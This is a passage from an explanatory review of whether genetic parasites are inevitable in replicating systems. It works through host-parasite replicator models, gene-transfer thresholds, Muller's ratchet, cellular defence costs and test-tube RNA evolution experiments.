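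Suppose that hosts and parasites decay at the same rate and that q is 3. If e = 4 and α = 0.1, the limit on q is 5/1.4, or 3.57, and the hosts are safe because each parasite leaves an average of only 0.84 copies in its lifetime. If e stays at 4 but α is 0.5, the limit is 5/3, or 1.67, and the parasite invades, leaving an average of 1.8 copies. Both defences slow the parasite by the same factor. The second fails because it slows the hosts so much that the population settles where more replicase and raw material are available per strand, which also helps the parasites.

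Without any defence, the limit is e_P/e_R. Koonin and colleagues say that an undefended population obviously cannot resist invasion, which is true if the two decay rates are equal and q is above 1. But a parasite that has lost only one letter in a thousand would be kept out if it decayed one per cent faster than its host. Decay could also favour the parasite. If every bond in a strand is equally likely to break, a parasite a third of its host's length lasts three times as long. With a q of 3, it is then as hard to exclude as a parasite with a q of 9 and the same lifetime as the host.

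### How strong a defence can get

As long as α is below 1, strengthening the defence raises the limit on q, but never as far as 1/α. When e is very large, the 1s in (1 + e)/(1 + αe) hardly matter, so the ratio is close to 1/α. With α = 0.5, no defence can keep out a parasite with a q of 2 or more. With α = 0.1, a defence can in principle exclude any parasite with a q below 10, but the strength it needs rises steeply: e must be above 2.9 for a q of 3, above 20 for a q of 7, and above 80 for a q of 9. If the decay rates differ, the ceiling is e_P/(αe_R) instead of 1/α.

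This ceiling follows from the formula that Koonin and colleagues chose, in which the slowing of the host grows in step with the strength of the defence. If a defence instead slowed its host by a factor of 1.1 regardless of its strength, the limit on q would be (1 + e)/1.1, which has no ceiling. Whether real defences have a ceiling depends on how their burden on the host grows as they improve, which is an assumption in the model.

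Hosts must also survive their own defence. Without parasites, a steady population requires

R(1 − R/K) = e_R(1 + αe).

The left side is largest when R is half of K, where it equals K/4. A steady population of hosts is therefore possible only if K is at least 4e_R(1 + αe), and at exactly that value any small loss would destroy the population. Berezovskaya and colleagues print this threshold as 4(1 + (1 + αe)e_R) in their formula for the steady states, with an extra 1 inside the bracket. This must be a misprint, because the boundary they draw between survival and collapse matches the expression derived here.

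When K exceeds the threshold, the equation has two solutions:

R = [K ± √(K² − 4Ke_R(1 + αe))]/2.

The larger one is the normal population. The smaller one is the minimum needed to survive. Below it, hosts meet too rarely to replace those that decay, and the population dies out. If both decay rates are 1 and K is 20, undefended hosts settle at 18.9 and need at least 1.06 to survive, in the model's units. A defence with e = 4 and α = 0.1 lowers the normal population slightly, to 18.5, but raises the minimum by almost half, to 1.5.

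The hosts' need to survive also lowers the limit on q. With K = 20 and α = 0.1, hosts die out even without parasites when e exceeds 40. At e = 40, the limit on q is 8.2, so parasites with a q between 8.2 and 10 can invade any host population that can survive.

### Why hosts and parasites do not coexist

In the 2017 model, hosts hold steady only when φ equals e_R(1 + αe), and parasites hold steady only when φ equals e_P(1 + e)/q. A steady mixture of the two is therefore possible only if these values are equal. Otherwise, the side that holds steady at the lower φ has the advantage at every moment.

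If the parasite is the side that needs the lower φ, the hosts cannot recover. Undefended hosts with a decay rate of 1 need a φ of 1, while parasites with a q of 3 need only a third of that. Whenever φ is high enough for the hosts to stop declining, the parasites are still multiplying and using up resources. Eventually the hosts disappear, and the parasites decay because there is no replicase left to copy them.

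Berezovskaya and colleagues divide the combinations of q and e into three regions. In one, the defence is so burdensome that hosts die out even without parasites. In another, the parasite is too strong for the defence, and both hosts and parasites die out. In the third, the parasite-free state is stable, and a small number of parasites dies out. This stability contradicts the 2017 claim if "unstable" has its ordinary mathematical meaning. Extinction of both hosts and parasites is stable in all three regions, because a small enough host population always dies out. Even a well-defended population can therefore collapse if enough parasites arrive at once to use up its resources and push it below the minimum size it needs to survive.

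Making the parasite more harmful does not produce lasting coexistence either. Berezovskaya and colleagues added a term, −bRP, for the direct damage parasites do to hosts. The model then has equilibria where hosts and parasites coexist, but only if the parasite is too weak to spread when rare, and all of these equilibria are unstable.

Models of viruses inside cells, which treat the replicase as a separate quantity, give similar results. *Global bifurcation in a virus, defective genomes, satellite RNAs tripartite system* (Llopis-Almela, Lázaro and colleagues, 2024) includes a satellite RNA, an unrelated strand that uses the virus's replicase. If the replicase copies the satellite more slowly than it makes intact copies of the virus, the satellite dies out. If it copies the satellite faster, everything dies out. The virus and satellite coexist only if the two rates are exactly equal. When the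 rates are nearly equal, whatever is dying out takes a very long time to disappear, in inverse proportion to the difference between the rates, so a temporary mixture could look permanent in an experiment.

The same model also contains defective genomes, which do persist because the replicase's errors keep producing them. In one example, the virus has a copying rate of 0.875, but a fifth of its copies are defective, so its effective rate is 0.7. Selection works against the defective genomes because they multiply more slowly, at 0.6, but in the steady state there are still 1.75 of them for every complete one. If the defective genomes' rate reached 0.7, the system would collapse.

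The 2017 equations have no term for new parasites created by copying errors, although the accompanying argument depends on such errors. If errors added one new parasite per hundred host copies in the earlier example, where each parasite leaves 0.84 copies, the population would settle into a stable state with about six parasites for every hundred hosts. The hosts would not be in danger, but they would never be free of parasites. This supports the claim that parasites persist, but not the claim that they do serious harm.

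Turner, Crespo and colleagues (2026), in *Polymerase-mediated quasispecies dynamics*, studied defective genomes that depend entirely on a complete virus for their replicase. The complete virus can survive only if the replicase prefers it as a template. If one copy in ten is defective, more than 52.6 per cent of the replicase must work on complete genomes. Without a preference, the population dies out at every error rate above zero, as in the well-mixed RNA models that Higgs described. Even with a sufficient preference, a population can die out if new replicase takes too long to become active, because genomes decay during the delay and too few may remain for the population to recover.

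### Parasites that live off their hosts

To obtain lasting coexistence, Berezovskaya and colleagues removed the resource bracket from the parasite's equation and left the host's unchanged:

dR/dt = R²/(1 + αe) × [1 − (R + P/q)/K] − e_R R

dP/dt = qRP/(1 + e) − e_P P

They had in mind a specialised parasite, such as a small virus or a transposon, that takes everything it needs from the host, so it never runs short of materials as long as it can find hosts. It still burdens them, because P/q remains in the hosts' equation.

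The parasite population now holds steady at only one number of hosts, (1 + e)e_P/q. If this number is above the normal host population found earlier, the parasites die out. If it is below the minimum host population, the parasites drive the hosts below that minimum and both die out. If it is between the two, there is a steady state in which both survive, but it is not always stable.

The mixture is stable if the number of hosts is above √(Ke_R(1 + αe)), the geometric mean of the normal and minimum populations. Just below this threshold, a small disturbance grows into a lasting oscillation, in which parasites multiply, hosts decline, parasites decline and hosts recover. With a stronger parasite, the swings become so wide that the host population falls below its minimum.

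The outcomes below are for a strong defence (e = 20 and α = 0.1), with K = 20 and both decay rates equal to 1. In each case, a few parasites enter a normal population of hosts.

| Parasite advantage q | Parasites share the hosts' resources | Parasites live off the hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.29 | Parasites die out | Parasites die out |
| 1.29 to 2.71 | Parasites die out | Steady coexistence |
| 2.71 to 5.71 | Parasites die out | Oscillation at the lower end, collapse at the upper end |
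| 5.71 to 7 | Parasites die out | Collapse |
| Above 7 | Collapse | Collapse |

When q is 2, the mixture settles at 10.5 hosts and 7.6 parasites, compared with 16.3 hosts when there are no parasites. The parasites permanently reduce the number of hosts by more than a third, but the hosts remain far from extinction.

In this model, hosts and parasites can coexist only if the hosts have a defence. If the decay rates are equal and q is at least 1, parasites can survive on fewer undefended hosts than the hosts themselves need to survive, so an undefended population always collapses. Berezovskaya and colleagues infer that life may have made innumerable "false starts", in which early replicators and their parasites died out together before defences could balance the two.

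Parasites that live off their hosts are also harder to exclude. When K is 20 and α is 0.1, the strongest defence that hosts can survive keeps out parasites with a q of up to 4.1, half the limit in the original model. K matters in this model because more hosts mean more encounters, and the shortage of materials no longer holds the parasite back. Raising K can also destabilise a steady mixture. In the example with a q of 2, the numbers start to oscillate once K passes about 37.

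### The reviewers' doubts

Alex Best, who works on more conventional models of infection, reviewed the 2018 paper and found its starting point puzzling. He asked why host growth should depend on R², which makes total extinction possible at all times, and why parasites should share the hosts' carrying capacity K. He thought the modified model was a more natural place to start. Berezovskaya and colleagues answered that both features suit a mixture of RNA molecules, which must encounter a replicase and use the same building blocks. They had begun with the original model to show that a parasite too similar to its host either dies out or destroys the whole system.

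Their answer is reasonable for RNA, but most known hosts are cells. A cell carries its own replicase and does not have to meet another cell before it can copy its genome. Its growth is therefore closer to R than to R². If R replaces R² in the host's equation, and hosts and parasites continue to share K, the host holds steady when

1 − (R + P/q)/K = e_R(1 + αe),

while the parasite's condition still involves φ, which is R times the left side. The two conditions are now different and can both be true. Wherever they give positive numbers of hosts and parasites, the mixture is stable. Extinction also stops being stable, because a few cells can multiply as long as they divide faster than they die.

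The result that hosts and parasites cannot coexist therefore depends on R² as much as on the shared K. This agrees with the 2018 paper's general conclusion that the two must reproduce in different ways, but it shows that a parasite need not get all its materials from its host. Similarly, Llopis-Almela and colleagues report that an earlier model of the same three viral elements, which did not include the replicase as a separate quantity, allowed all three to coexist under some conditions.

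Another reviewer, Olivier Tenaillon, pointed out that q in the model both speeds up a parasite's copying and reduces the resources it uses, so an extremely small parasite would multiply at an almost unlimited rate while using almost nothing. He wondered whether separating the two effects might make coexistence possible. It would not in the original equations, because however much each parasite uses, hosts and parasites still depend on the same φ, and coexistence would require φ to have two different values at once.

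Tenaillon also noted that the model's parasites depend completely on their hosts from the start. Some real viruses can partly copy themselves while also using products made by others. He suggested that parasites able to coexist with their hosts could emerge gradually from this partial dependence if groups competed. Berezovskaya and colleagues responded by stating the assumption of complete dependence more clearly, but they did not model the gradual route.

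### A model based on ratios

*A Ratio-Dependent Model of Replicator-Genetic Parasite Coevolution* (Berezovskaya, Karev and Koonin, 2021) describes a model in which the outcome depends on the ratio of hosts to parasites. Its parameters include the hosts' carrying capacity, the damage that parasites do, their copying advantage and their death rate. Over a large and unbounded range of these values, the parasite-free state is a saddle, meaning that the population returns to it if some hosts die, but moves away from it if even a very small number of parasites enter. The parasites then spread, and hosts and parasites either coexist stably or both go extinct.

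This is the most direct mathematical support for the claim that parasite-free states are unstable, because it does not require hosts to lose a defence first. However, the result depends partly on the choice of model. In ratio-dependent models generally, a rare parasite has many hosts to itself even when hosts are scarce, so it can multiply at close to its maximum rate. This assumption is more realistic for parasites that are good at finding hosts than for molecules that meet at random. The result also holds for a large range of values, but not for all of them. The paper's abstract calls the results "compatible with the hypothesis" that genetic parasites are inherent to life, which is weaker than proof.

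### The loss of unused defences

In the 2017 model, a population with a good enough defence is stable as long as e stays the same. Koonin and colleagues argue that it becomes unstable because unused defences are gradually lost, and Berezovskaya and colleagues make the same argument. Their claim that parasite-free states cannot last therefore depends on a process that neither model includes, since both treat e as a constant and have only one kind of host.

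Adding a second kind of host that lacks the defence shows what the step requires. The 2017 appendix places the defence in the replicase. In a well-mixed population, every strand meets the same mixture of defended and undefended replicases, so a mutant that makes a faster, undefended replicase speeds up the copying of all hosts equally and gains no advantage. Selection therefore does not remove the defence, which is lost only through copying errors. For early replicators, this loss could still be quick. At one error per thousand letters, half of all lineages would have a change in a 100-letter defence after about seven rounds of copying, although many changes would be harmless.

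The outcome is different if the defence slows only the hosts that carry it, for example by making their strands longer. With e = 4 and α = 0.1, an undefended host leaves about 1.4 copies in its lifetime, while a defended one leaves 1. If one host in a thousand is undefended at the start, over 5 per cent are undefended after about ten lifetimes, and a parasite with q = 3, which could not spread before, now can. After about 18 lifetimes, half the hosts are undefended. A defence that slows its host by only one per cent, as in the earlier example, would last far longer.

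Regular invasions would not necessarily preserve the defence either. Parasites in the 2017 model harm hosts only by using up shared resources, so defended and undefended hosts suffer equally when parasites spread. The undefended hosts therefore keep their advantage, and the population can lose its defence even while parasites are present. Selection can maintain a defence only if the benefit goes to the hosts that have it, as when each host is enclosed in its own cell.

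## Why have cells not got rid of their parasites?

A cell that keeps a parasite out gets the benefit itself, so selection should favour cells that do so, and to some extent this works. According to *Microbial defenses against mobile genetic elements and viruses*, mobile elements rarely stay in one genome for long, and different strains tend to carry very different sets of dormant viruses, plasmids and transposons. Iranzo told Zyga that genetic parasites seem to be spreading in some species and declining in others. So individual lineages do lose their parasites, but new ones keep arriving.

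Iranzo, Puigbo and colleagues argued in 2016 that parasites need a minimum rate of gene transfer to persist, and that cells that cut transfer below that rate risk Muller's ratchet.

### How much transfer a parasite needs

Let x be the share of cells that carry an element. In each generation, a carrier passes the element to t other cells if almost none of them have it yet. Carriers lose the element by deletion at a rate l, and it slows their growth by a fraction c. The share then changes at the rate

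dx/dt = (t − c)x(1 − x) − lx.

The factor 1 − x appears because transfer to a cell that already has the element achieves nothing, and because the cost c matters only in competition with cells that lack it. While the element is rare, 1 − x is close to 1, so the element spreads only if

t > l + c.

Suppose an element slows its host's growth by 0.1 per cent (c = 0.001) and one carrier in 10,000 loses it in each generation (l = 0.0001). The element persists only if its transfer rate, t, is above 0.0011, or one transfer per carrier about every 900 generations. The share of cells carrying it then settles at 1 − l/(t − c), which is half if t is 0.0012 and nine-tenths if t is 0.002. Even at nine-tenths, the average cell grows only 0.09 per cent more slowly than it would without the element. If t is 0.001, the element dies out, but its share takes about 7,000 generations to halve.

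An element that also copies itself within a genome needs slightly less transfer to persist, because a cell must lose every copy to be free of it. If each extra copy reduces the cell's fitness as much as the first, duplication at a rate d lowers the threshold transfer rate by at most d.

### What the elements cost their hosts

In *Disentangling the effects of selection and loss bias on gene dynamics* (2017), Iranzo, Cuesta and colleagues used 678 microbial genomes to estimate how much several kinds of genetic element harm the cell. They sorted the genomes into 35 groups of close relatives, all but one of them bacterial, and used each group's family tree to work out how often genes had been duplicated and lost. Genes that seemed neither to help nor to harm the cell were duplicated about once for every eight losses, a ratio of 0.125. Two ways of choosing these genes gave almost the same ratio.

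Selection against a gene lowers this ratio, because cells with more copies leave fewer descendants and the gene seems to disappear faster than deletion alone would remove it. If r is the true ratio of duplication to loss and rₑ is the apparent one, the gene's effect on fitness, s, is given by

s/l = (1 − rₑ)(rₑ − r)/rₑ.

For the genes of dormant viruses, or prophages, rₑ was 0.047. The formula gives about −1.6, so selection removes prophage genes about 1.6 times as fast as deletion does. Deletion is about twice as important as selection for plasmids and about five times as important for transposons.

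The genomes give only the ratio of cost to loss. To calculate the cost, Iranzo and colleagues took loss rates from laboratory experiments, which ranged from 5 to 40 losses per billion gene copies per generation. The table gives the resulting costs and the minimum transfer rate, calculated as l + c. Each range runs from the value at the lowest loss rate to the value at the highest.

| Type of gene | Cost relative to loss | Cost per generation, in billionths | Transfers needed per billion copies per generation |
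|---|---|---|---|
| Transposon | 0.18 | 0.9 to 7 | 6 to 47 |
| Conjugative plasmid | 0.53 | 2.7 to 21 | 8 to 61 |
| Prophage | 1.56 | 8 to 62 | 13 to 102 |
| Toxin-antitoxin | 2.2 | 11 to 88 | 16 to 128 |

A typical prophage gene can therefore persist if it reaches a new cell once every 10 to 80 million generations. Duplication would lower these thresholds by at most an eighth of the loss rate. Iranzo and colleagues describe prophages as the class that reduces host fitness most, although they report higher medians for toxin-antitoxin genes.

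Transposons multiply within a genome in bursts. Without bursts, the model of Iranzo and colleagues predicted an average of 0.08 copies per transposon family, but the genomes had 0.25. The model came close to the observed number when it included one burst of about four copies for every 25 losses. The harm shown in the table applies mainly to the long quiet periods, because bursts are too quick for this method to measure their harm.

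Large genomes contain more parasites than small ones, even though microbes with large genomes tend to live in large populations, where selection is most effective. Iranzo and colleagues found that the parasites' rate of transfer relative to loss rises with genome size. They suggest that a large genome has more places where a parasite can insert itself without doing much damage. This fits the idea that parasites persist because of transfer, not weak selection.

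*How genetic parasites persist despite the purge of natural selection* reports that all four kinds of element transfer faster than the minimum rate they need to persist. This result checks that the theory is consistent more than it independently tests it, because elements that transferred too slowly would mostly have vanished before anyone sequenced their hosts.

### Can a plasmid survive purely as a parasite?

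Biologists had argued for decades about whether transfer between cells is fast enough to maintain genetic parasites. *Dynamics of bacterial insertion sequences* describes the dispute over insertion sequences, which are simple bacterial transposons. Condit and colleagues concluded that observed transfer rates were too low to maintain them as parasites. Bichsel and colleagues answered that a low rate is enough if insertion sequences reduce the host's fitness by even less.

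For plasmids, the answer depends on when their burden on the cell is measured. *Mobile Compensatory Mutations Promote Plasmid Survival* gives an approximate threshold for how often a plasmid with no useful genes must spread to new cells to persist. If cells rarely lose the plasmid, this rate is about the growth rate multiplied by the fraction by which the plasmid slows growth. In a culture growing at a rate of 1 per hour, each cell carrying a plasmid that slows growth by 5 per cent would have to pass it to a new cell about once every 20 hours. The burden of such a plasmid would be more than a million times the highest estimate for plasmid genes in the table.

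Bergstrom, Lipsitch and Levin (2000), in *Natural selection, infectious transfer and the existence conditions for bacterial plasmids*, argued that real plasmids do not spread fast enough to survive as parasites. They also proved that, if so, carrying useful genes is not enough to keep a plasmid from dying out. A useful gene will eventually move to the chromosome, and cells that have it there get the benefit without the burden of the plasmid. *Introduction: the secret lives of microbial mobile genetic elements* makes the same point about mobile elements in general.

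Their solution was that plasmids persist because they keep encountering cells that lack the useful gene. A strain with a new advantage may arrive from elsewhere and displace the residents, along with any genes on their chromosomes that suited local conditions. A plasmid carrying such genes can spread into the newcomers and survive. It can also carry a gene back and forth between strains that need it at different times. A plasmid that survives in this way is a parasite only some of the time, so its persistence is weaker evidence that pure parasites are inevitable.

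The large burdens measured in the laboratory and the tiny ones estimated from genomes can both be right. The genome estimates average over long periods and many environments, including those where an element was useful. Mutations can also reduce a plasmid's initial burden. This reduction is easier to explain if the burden comes from particular harmful interactions between plasmid and host than if it comes from the general demands of making the plasmid's proteins. The same introduction describes a test of the second explanation by Rodríguez-Beltrán and colleagues, who used cells with weakened protein production. If that explanation were right, plasmids should have burdened these cells more than healthy ones, but they did not, and some burdened them less.

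### Muller's ratchet

If parasites depend on transfer, a population could get rid of them by blocking all foreign DNA. The second step of the 2016 argument is that such a population would decay.

Takeuchi, Kaneko and Koonin (2013), in *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*, simulated the process in a population of 100,000 cells. Each harmful mutation lowered fitness by 1 per cent. If U is the average number of new harmful mutations per genome in each generation and s is the harm done by each one, the number of cells in the fittest class is on average

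N e^(−U/s),

where N is the size of the population. When U was 0.046, about 1,000 cells were in this class. When U was 0.069, only about 100 were. The number fluctuates by chance, and sooner or later it reaches zero. Without transfer or reverse mutations, nothing can bring the class back. The cells with one more mutation are now the fittest, and the same thing eventually happens to them. Each such loss is a click of the ratchet.

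A cell that takes up DNA can replace a damaged gene with a good copy. Takeuchi and colleagues assumed that all this DNA came from dead cells, which on average have more mutations than living ones. In the slower of the two cases, a dead cell has five or six mutations spread across 100 segments of its genome. A random segment therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of bringing in a new mutation. For a cell with one damaged segment, the chance of a repair is only about 1 per cent.

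Transfer nevertheless stopped the ratchet in the simulations. Selection removes the cells that transfer has made worse, while the rare repairs keep recreating the fittest class. This works only while a good copy of the gene survives, either in living cells or in DNA left by dead ones. Takeuchi and colleagues also divided the population into 16 groups. When transfer was frequent and loose DNA moved quickly between the groups, the divided population resisted the ratchet better than a single population of the same size, because a gene damaged in one group was often intact in another.

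*Horizontal gene transfer: essentiality and evolvability in prokaryotes* concludes that gaining genes by transfer is the only real escape from the ratchet, and that a lower mutation rate merely slows it. Other theoretical work contradicts this. *Rare beneficial mutations cannot halt Muller's ratchet in spatial populations* (2018) notes that beneficial mutations at any rate above zero are enough to reverse the decline in a large, well-mixed population, but finds that rare ones are not enough when the population is spread out in space. *Finite genome size can halt Muller's ratchet* shows that the ratchet slows with every click in a genome of limited length, and can stop.

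Whether the ratchet turns depends heavily on population size. In *E. coli*, with 0.001 mutations per genome and an effective population size of 100 million, the fittest class would contain about 90 million cells if every mutation were harmful and reduced fitness by 1 per cent, and it would practically never disappear. If each mutation reduced fitness by only 0.01 per cent, the class would contain about 4,500 cells. In the simulations, the ratchet turned quickly when the size of this class multiplied by s, the loss of fitness per mutation, was about 1. Here the product is below 0.5, so the ratchet would turn, though each click would do very little harm. In a population of 1,000, mutations ten times as harmful would accumulate just as readily.

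So the second step of the argument is strong for small, isolated populations and weaker for large ones. A large population that took up no DNA would still decay through mutations of very small effect, unless beneficial mutations made up for them, but it might stay free of parasites for a long time first.

### Could cells accept genes and refuse parasites?

Iranzo, Puigbo and colleagues assumed that a cell cannot lower the transfer of parasites without also lowering the transfer that protects it from the ratchet. But the two kinds of transfer differ. Takeuchi and colleagues distinguish transformation, in which a cell uses its own machinery to take up loose DNA, from conjugation and transduction. In conjugation, a plasmid moves through a tube between cells, and in transduction, a virus carries bacterial DNA by accident. Both can be side effects of parasites spreading. Many microbes also have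 genes for gene transfer agents, defective virus particles that pack apparently random pieces of the cell's DNA and deliver them to other cells.

A cell could in principle block conjugation and viruses, rely on transformation, and be selective about the DNA it takes up. This could keep out many parasites, but probably not all. The usual way of inserting new DNA requires it to resemble the DNA it replaces, and insertion becomes exponentially rarer as the two differ more. A cell typically replaces a stretch of about 10,000 letters. A prophage as long as phage lambda is nearly five times that length, so it would not fit in one piece. But a transposon of one or two thousand letters fits easily, and it is inserted too if the DNA on either side of it matches the cell's. The same process can also remove a transposon, by replacing the stretch that contains it with one that doesn't.

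Researchers disagree about whether selection would favour taking up DNA at all. In *The advantages and disadvantages of horizontal gene transfer and the emergence of the first species*, Vogan and Higgs (2011) modelled gene transfer that sometimes brings useful genes and sometimes useless or selfish ones. In their model, transfer was favourable when copying often lost genes, as it probably did in the earliest cells. At the lower loss rates of modern microbes, transfer was unfavourable on average, and cells should evolve to reduce it.

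Van Dijk and colleagues (2020), in *Slightly beneficial genes are retained by bacteria evolving DNA uptake*, reached a more favourable result. They found that a community that exchanges DNA can keep genes that help a cell too little to persist without transfer. In well-mixed models, exchange did not evolve, because cells that avoided the risk of taking up harmful elements did better than their neighbours. In spatial models, which represent conditions such as a film of bacteria on a surface, exchange did evolve, and it persisted even though it let harmful elements in. The benefit of exchange therefore depends on which cells live next to each other. Neighbours matter in a similar way for the RNA replicases that survive only when they copy their own relatives.

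It is harder to explain why cells give DNA away than why they accept it. In *The Gossip Paradox*, Jamieson-Lane and Blasius (2020) modelled a chromosomal gene that nearly stops its cell from sharing plasmids. These "secretive" cells began as a tenth of the population, and then a plasmid that raised growth by 1 per cent appeared in a single cell. When that cell was secretive, secretive cells made up about 40 per cent of the population by the time every cell had the plasmid. When it was a sharing cell, the proportion of sharing cells rose by only half a percentage point. In large populations, thousands of such plasmids had to appear before secretive cells took over, so other evolutionary influences could easily outweigh the effect. The model covers only useful plasmids, but it suggests that the donor's own genes gain little from conjugation. A plasmid that carries the genes for conjugation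 spreads itself whether or not the donor benefits.

This makes the persistence of parasites less dependent on Muller's ratchet. Even if cells would do better without conjugation, selection would still favour plasmids and viruses that get past the cells' barriers.

### Lineages with little transfer

The clearest apparent exceptions are bacteria that seem to have no genetic parasites, such as some that live permanently inside insects. The smallest genomes among these insect-dwelling bacteria have about 110,000 letters and 140 protein-coding genes. Bacteria in different insects rarely meet, so their transfer rate is close to zero. That is below the threshold, so they should lose their parasites.

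These bacteria should also suffer from Muller's ratchet, because only a few pass from mother to offspring, which keeps their populations small as well as isolated. Takeuchi and colleagues point to extreme gene loss and unusually fast protein evolution as signs that they do. Yet *Buchnera* has lived inside aphids for well over a hundred million years. It depends on the aphid for much of what it has lost, and aphids with badly damaged *Buchnera* leave fewer offspring, so selection among the insects helps keep the bacteria working. A parasite-free state can therefore last a very long time if something outside the replicator maintains it.

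Living inside a host cell does not by itself rid bacteria of genetic parasites. Iranzo and colleagues found frequent bursts of transposons in some groups of bacteria, including *Rickettsia*, which live inside animal cells. Their data included only three groups that live inside host cells, too few to establish a general rule.

In organisms with cell nuclei, sex does much of what horizontal transfer does in bacteria. *Genome expansion in early eukaryotes drove the transition from lateral gene transfer* argues that sex evolved because, as genomes grew, taking up loose DNA could no longer hold back the ratchet. When egg and sperm fuse, transposons from one parent can move into chromosomes from the other. *Birth, School, Work, Death, and Resurrection* explains that this lets transposons spread even if they lower the organism's fitness. If this is right, organisms that stop reproducing sexually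 should gradually lose their transposons.

Bast and colleagues (2019) found such a loss in *Asexual reproduction reduces transposable element load in experimental yeast populations*. They compared populations of baker's yeast that had evolved in the laboratory with and without sex. The number of transposons fell quickly in the asexual populations, though not to zero. Simulations suggested that the most likely cause was the evolution of transposons that left the genome more often.

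Bdelloid rotifers are microscopic animals in which nobody has ever found a male. Nowell and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of transposable elements in bdelloid rotifers*, examined the genomes of eight species and found many kinds of active transposon, at levels within the range of sexual species. Early searches had found very few, which seemed to confirm the theory. The 2021 study found no sign that hidden sex was spreading the transposons. The rotifers had unusually many genes for silencing transposons, which may limit the damage.

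The threshold formula fits this case poorly because it assumes that some competitors are parasite-free. If every animal has hundreds of copies of a parasite, the chance that one loses them all is negligible, so selection has no parasite-free genome to favour. Selection can still favour animals with fewer copies or better silencing. Parasites can therefore persist for millions of years even without transfer.

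### What defence costs

The remaining option is to let DNA in and destroy the parasites. *Reconstruction of the evolution of microbial defense systems* lists three drawbacks: this defense uses energy, can attack the cell's own genome, and can block useful gene transfer.

Restriction-modification systems show how the attacks arise. The cell makes an enzyme that cuts DNA at a certain short sequence, and protects its own DNA by chemically marking every copy of that sequence. A six-letter sequence occurs by chance about 1,100 times in the *E. coli* genome. If cells failed to mark one site in a million, the enzyme would cut the chromosome of about one cell in 900 in each generation. Cells can often repair such cuts, but not always.

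The marks let a cell recognise its own DNA without reading the whole genome, a step that Koonin and colleagues treated as necessary for full protection. But viruses can easily acquire the marks. If a virus escapes the enzyme once, the cell adds the same marks to the virus's DNA while copying it, and the virus's descendants can then infect other cells that have the system.

CRISPR-Cas systems store pieces of DNA from earlier invaders, usually about 30 letters long, and cut any DNA that matches. The chance that a random piece of this length also occurs in the *E. coli* genome is roughly one in 100 billion. A chance match is therefore a negligible danger compared with storing a piece of the cell's own DNA by mistake, which causes the system to cut the cell's chromosome.

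Iranzo and colleagues estimated that genes for defence against parasites lower fitness by 5 to 42 billionths per generation, about twice as much as plasmid genes and nearly six times as much as transposon genes. This net figure includes the benefit of protection. It is much better evidence than Landauer's principle for the 2017 defence model's assumption that defence slows its host. But it averages over times with and without parasites, so it does not show how quickly cells would lose a defence they no longer needed.

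Defence systems also differ in how much they reduce a cell's fitness. Restriction-modification genes reduce it about a twentieth as much as the average defence gene does. Toxin-antitoxin genes, which behave partly like parasites themselves, reduce it the most. If a cell loses these genes, the antitoxin breaks down before the toxin does, and the cell may die. The genes can therefore persist even if they harm the cell more than they protect it.

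Some parasites help control others. *Coexistence vs collapse in transposon populations* describes a model in which transposons that make no copying enzyme hold back those that do, as Alu may hold back LINE-1, even if the host suppresses neither. Iranzo, Wolf and Koonin (2026), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of defense systems in mobile genetic elements*, note that many microbial defence systems sit on viruses, plasmids and transposons, often more commonly than on the host's chromosome. Their model suggests that a major reason is that these elements compete for the same cells. A microbe that got rid of all its mobile elements would therefore lose many of its defences against new ones.

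## Do parasites appear when replicators are evolved in test tubes and computers?

Experiments that start from a single replicator can show how soon a population without parasites acquires them, which we can't learn from bacteria because they already have parasites. Koonin and colleagues rely on such work in the 2017 paper, where they write that parasites "invariably" appear in mathematical and computer models of evolving replicators. "Invariably" is too strong, because although parasites arose quickly in several systems, experimenters had to add them to one, and nobody has reported any in some of the newest.

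### RNA that shrank without a host

In 1967 Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman put RNA from Qβ, a virus of *E. coli*, into a test tube with purified Qβ replicase and the building blocks of RNA. After a short incubation they moved a small sample into a fresh tube with new enzyme and building blocks, and they did this 74 times. The RNA no longer had to infect bacteria, only to multiply fast. By the last transfer it had lost 83 per cent of its original length of about 4,200 letters. Strands as short as 218 letters, which popular accounts often attribute to this experiment, came from later experiments with the same enzyme.

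The experimenters supplied the replicase ready-made, and nothing in the tube produced it, not even the complete viral RNA. The replicase gene was therefore useless from the start, and a strand that lost it was not exploiting a host. Koonin and colleagues describe the end products as nearly "ultimate" parasites, meaning strands that consist of little more than a recognition signal. That description fits their structure, but the experiment supports only two of the argument's premises: that a strand can lose most of its sequence and still be a good template, and that shorter strands multiply faster.

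### Parasites from a single RNA

Norikazu Ichihashi's group in Japan built a system that does contain a host, an RNA about 2,040 letters long that encodes the catalytic part of Qβ replicase. The surrounding liquid contains the protein-making machinery of *E. coli* but no ready-made replicase, so a strand can multiply only if it or a neighbour has a working replicase gene.

In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020) divided this liquid into about two billion droplets in oil. They started with about six billion copies of one host strand and no parasites. After each five-hour round, they replaced four-fifths of the droplets with fresh ones and stirred hard, so that droplets fused, split and mixed their contents. They did not select strands or introduce mutations.

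A parasite appeared within two rounds, after at most ten hours of copying. It was about 220 letters long and had lost the entire replicase gene. For about the first 35 rounds it outnumbered its host, and their numbers rose and fell in turn. The hosts then became more numerous, probably because mutations in their replicase made it copy the parasite less well. After round 94, two longer kinds of parasite appeared, about 1,070 and 510 letters long.

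Furubayashi and colleagues tested whether hosts and parasites had adapted to each other by mixing equal amounts of one host and one parasite for three hours. The table shows how many times the parasite multiplied. A dash means they give no result for that pair.

| Parasite | With the original host | With a host from round 99 | With a host from round 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 letters, from round 13 | About 200 times | Hardly at all | – |
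| 1,070 letters, from round 99 | – | About 20 times | Less than twice |
| 510 letters, from round 115 | – | Hardly at all | About 20 times |

The first parasite severely harmed the original host but did much less harm to the host from round 99. The original host did not even double in competition with it, while the later host multiplied about 700-fold.

The later parasites were longer, which is odd if short strands always have the advantage. Furubayashi and colleagues suggest that the evolving replicase had come to depend more on a middle stretch of its own gene that the 220-letter parasite lacked. The new parasites kept part of that stretch. In terms of the 2017 argument, the hosts had moved slightly towards the protected design, in which the recognition signal covers the whole gene. Parasites could still exploit them, but only by carrying more of the gene, which reduced the advantage they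 got from being short.

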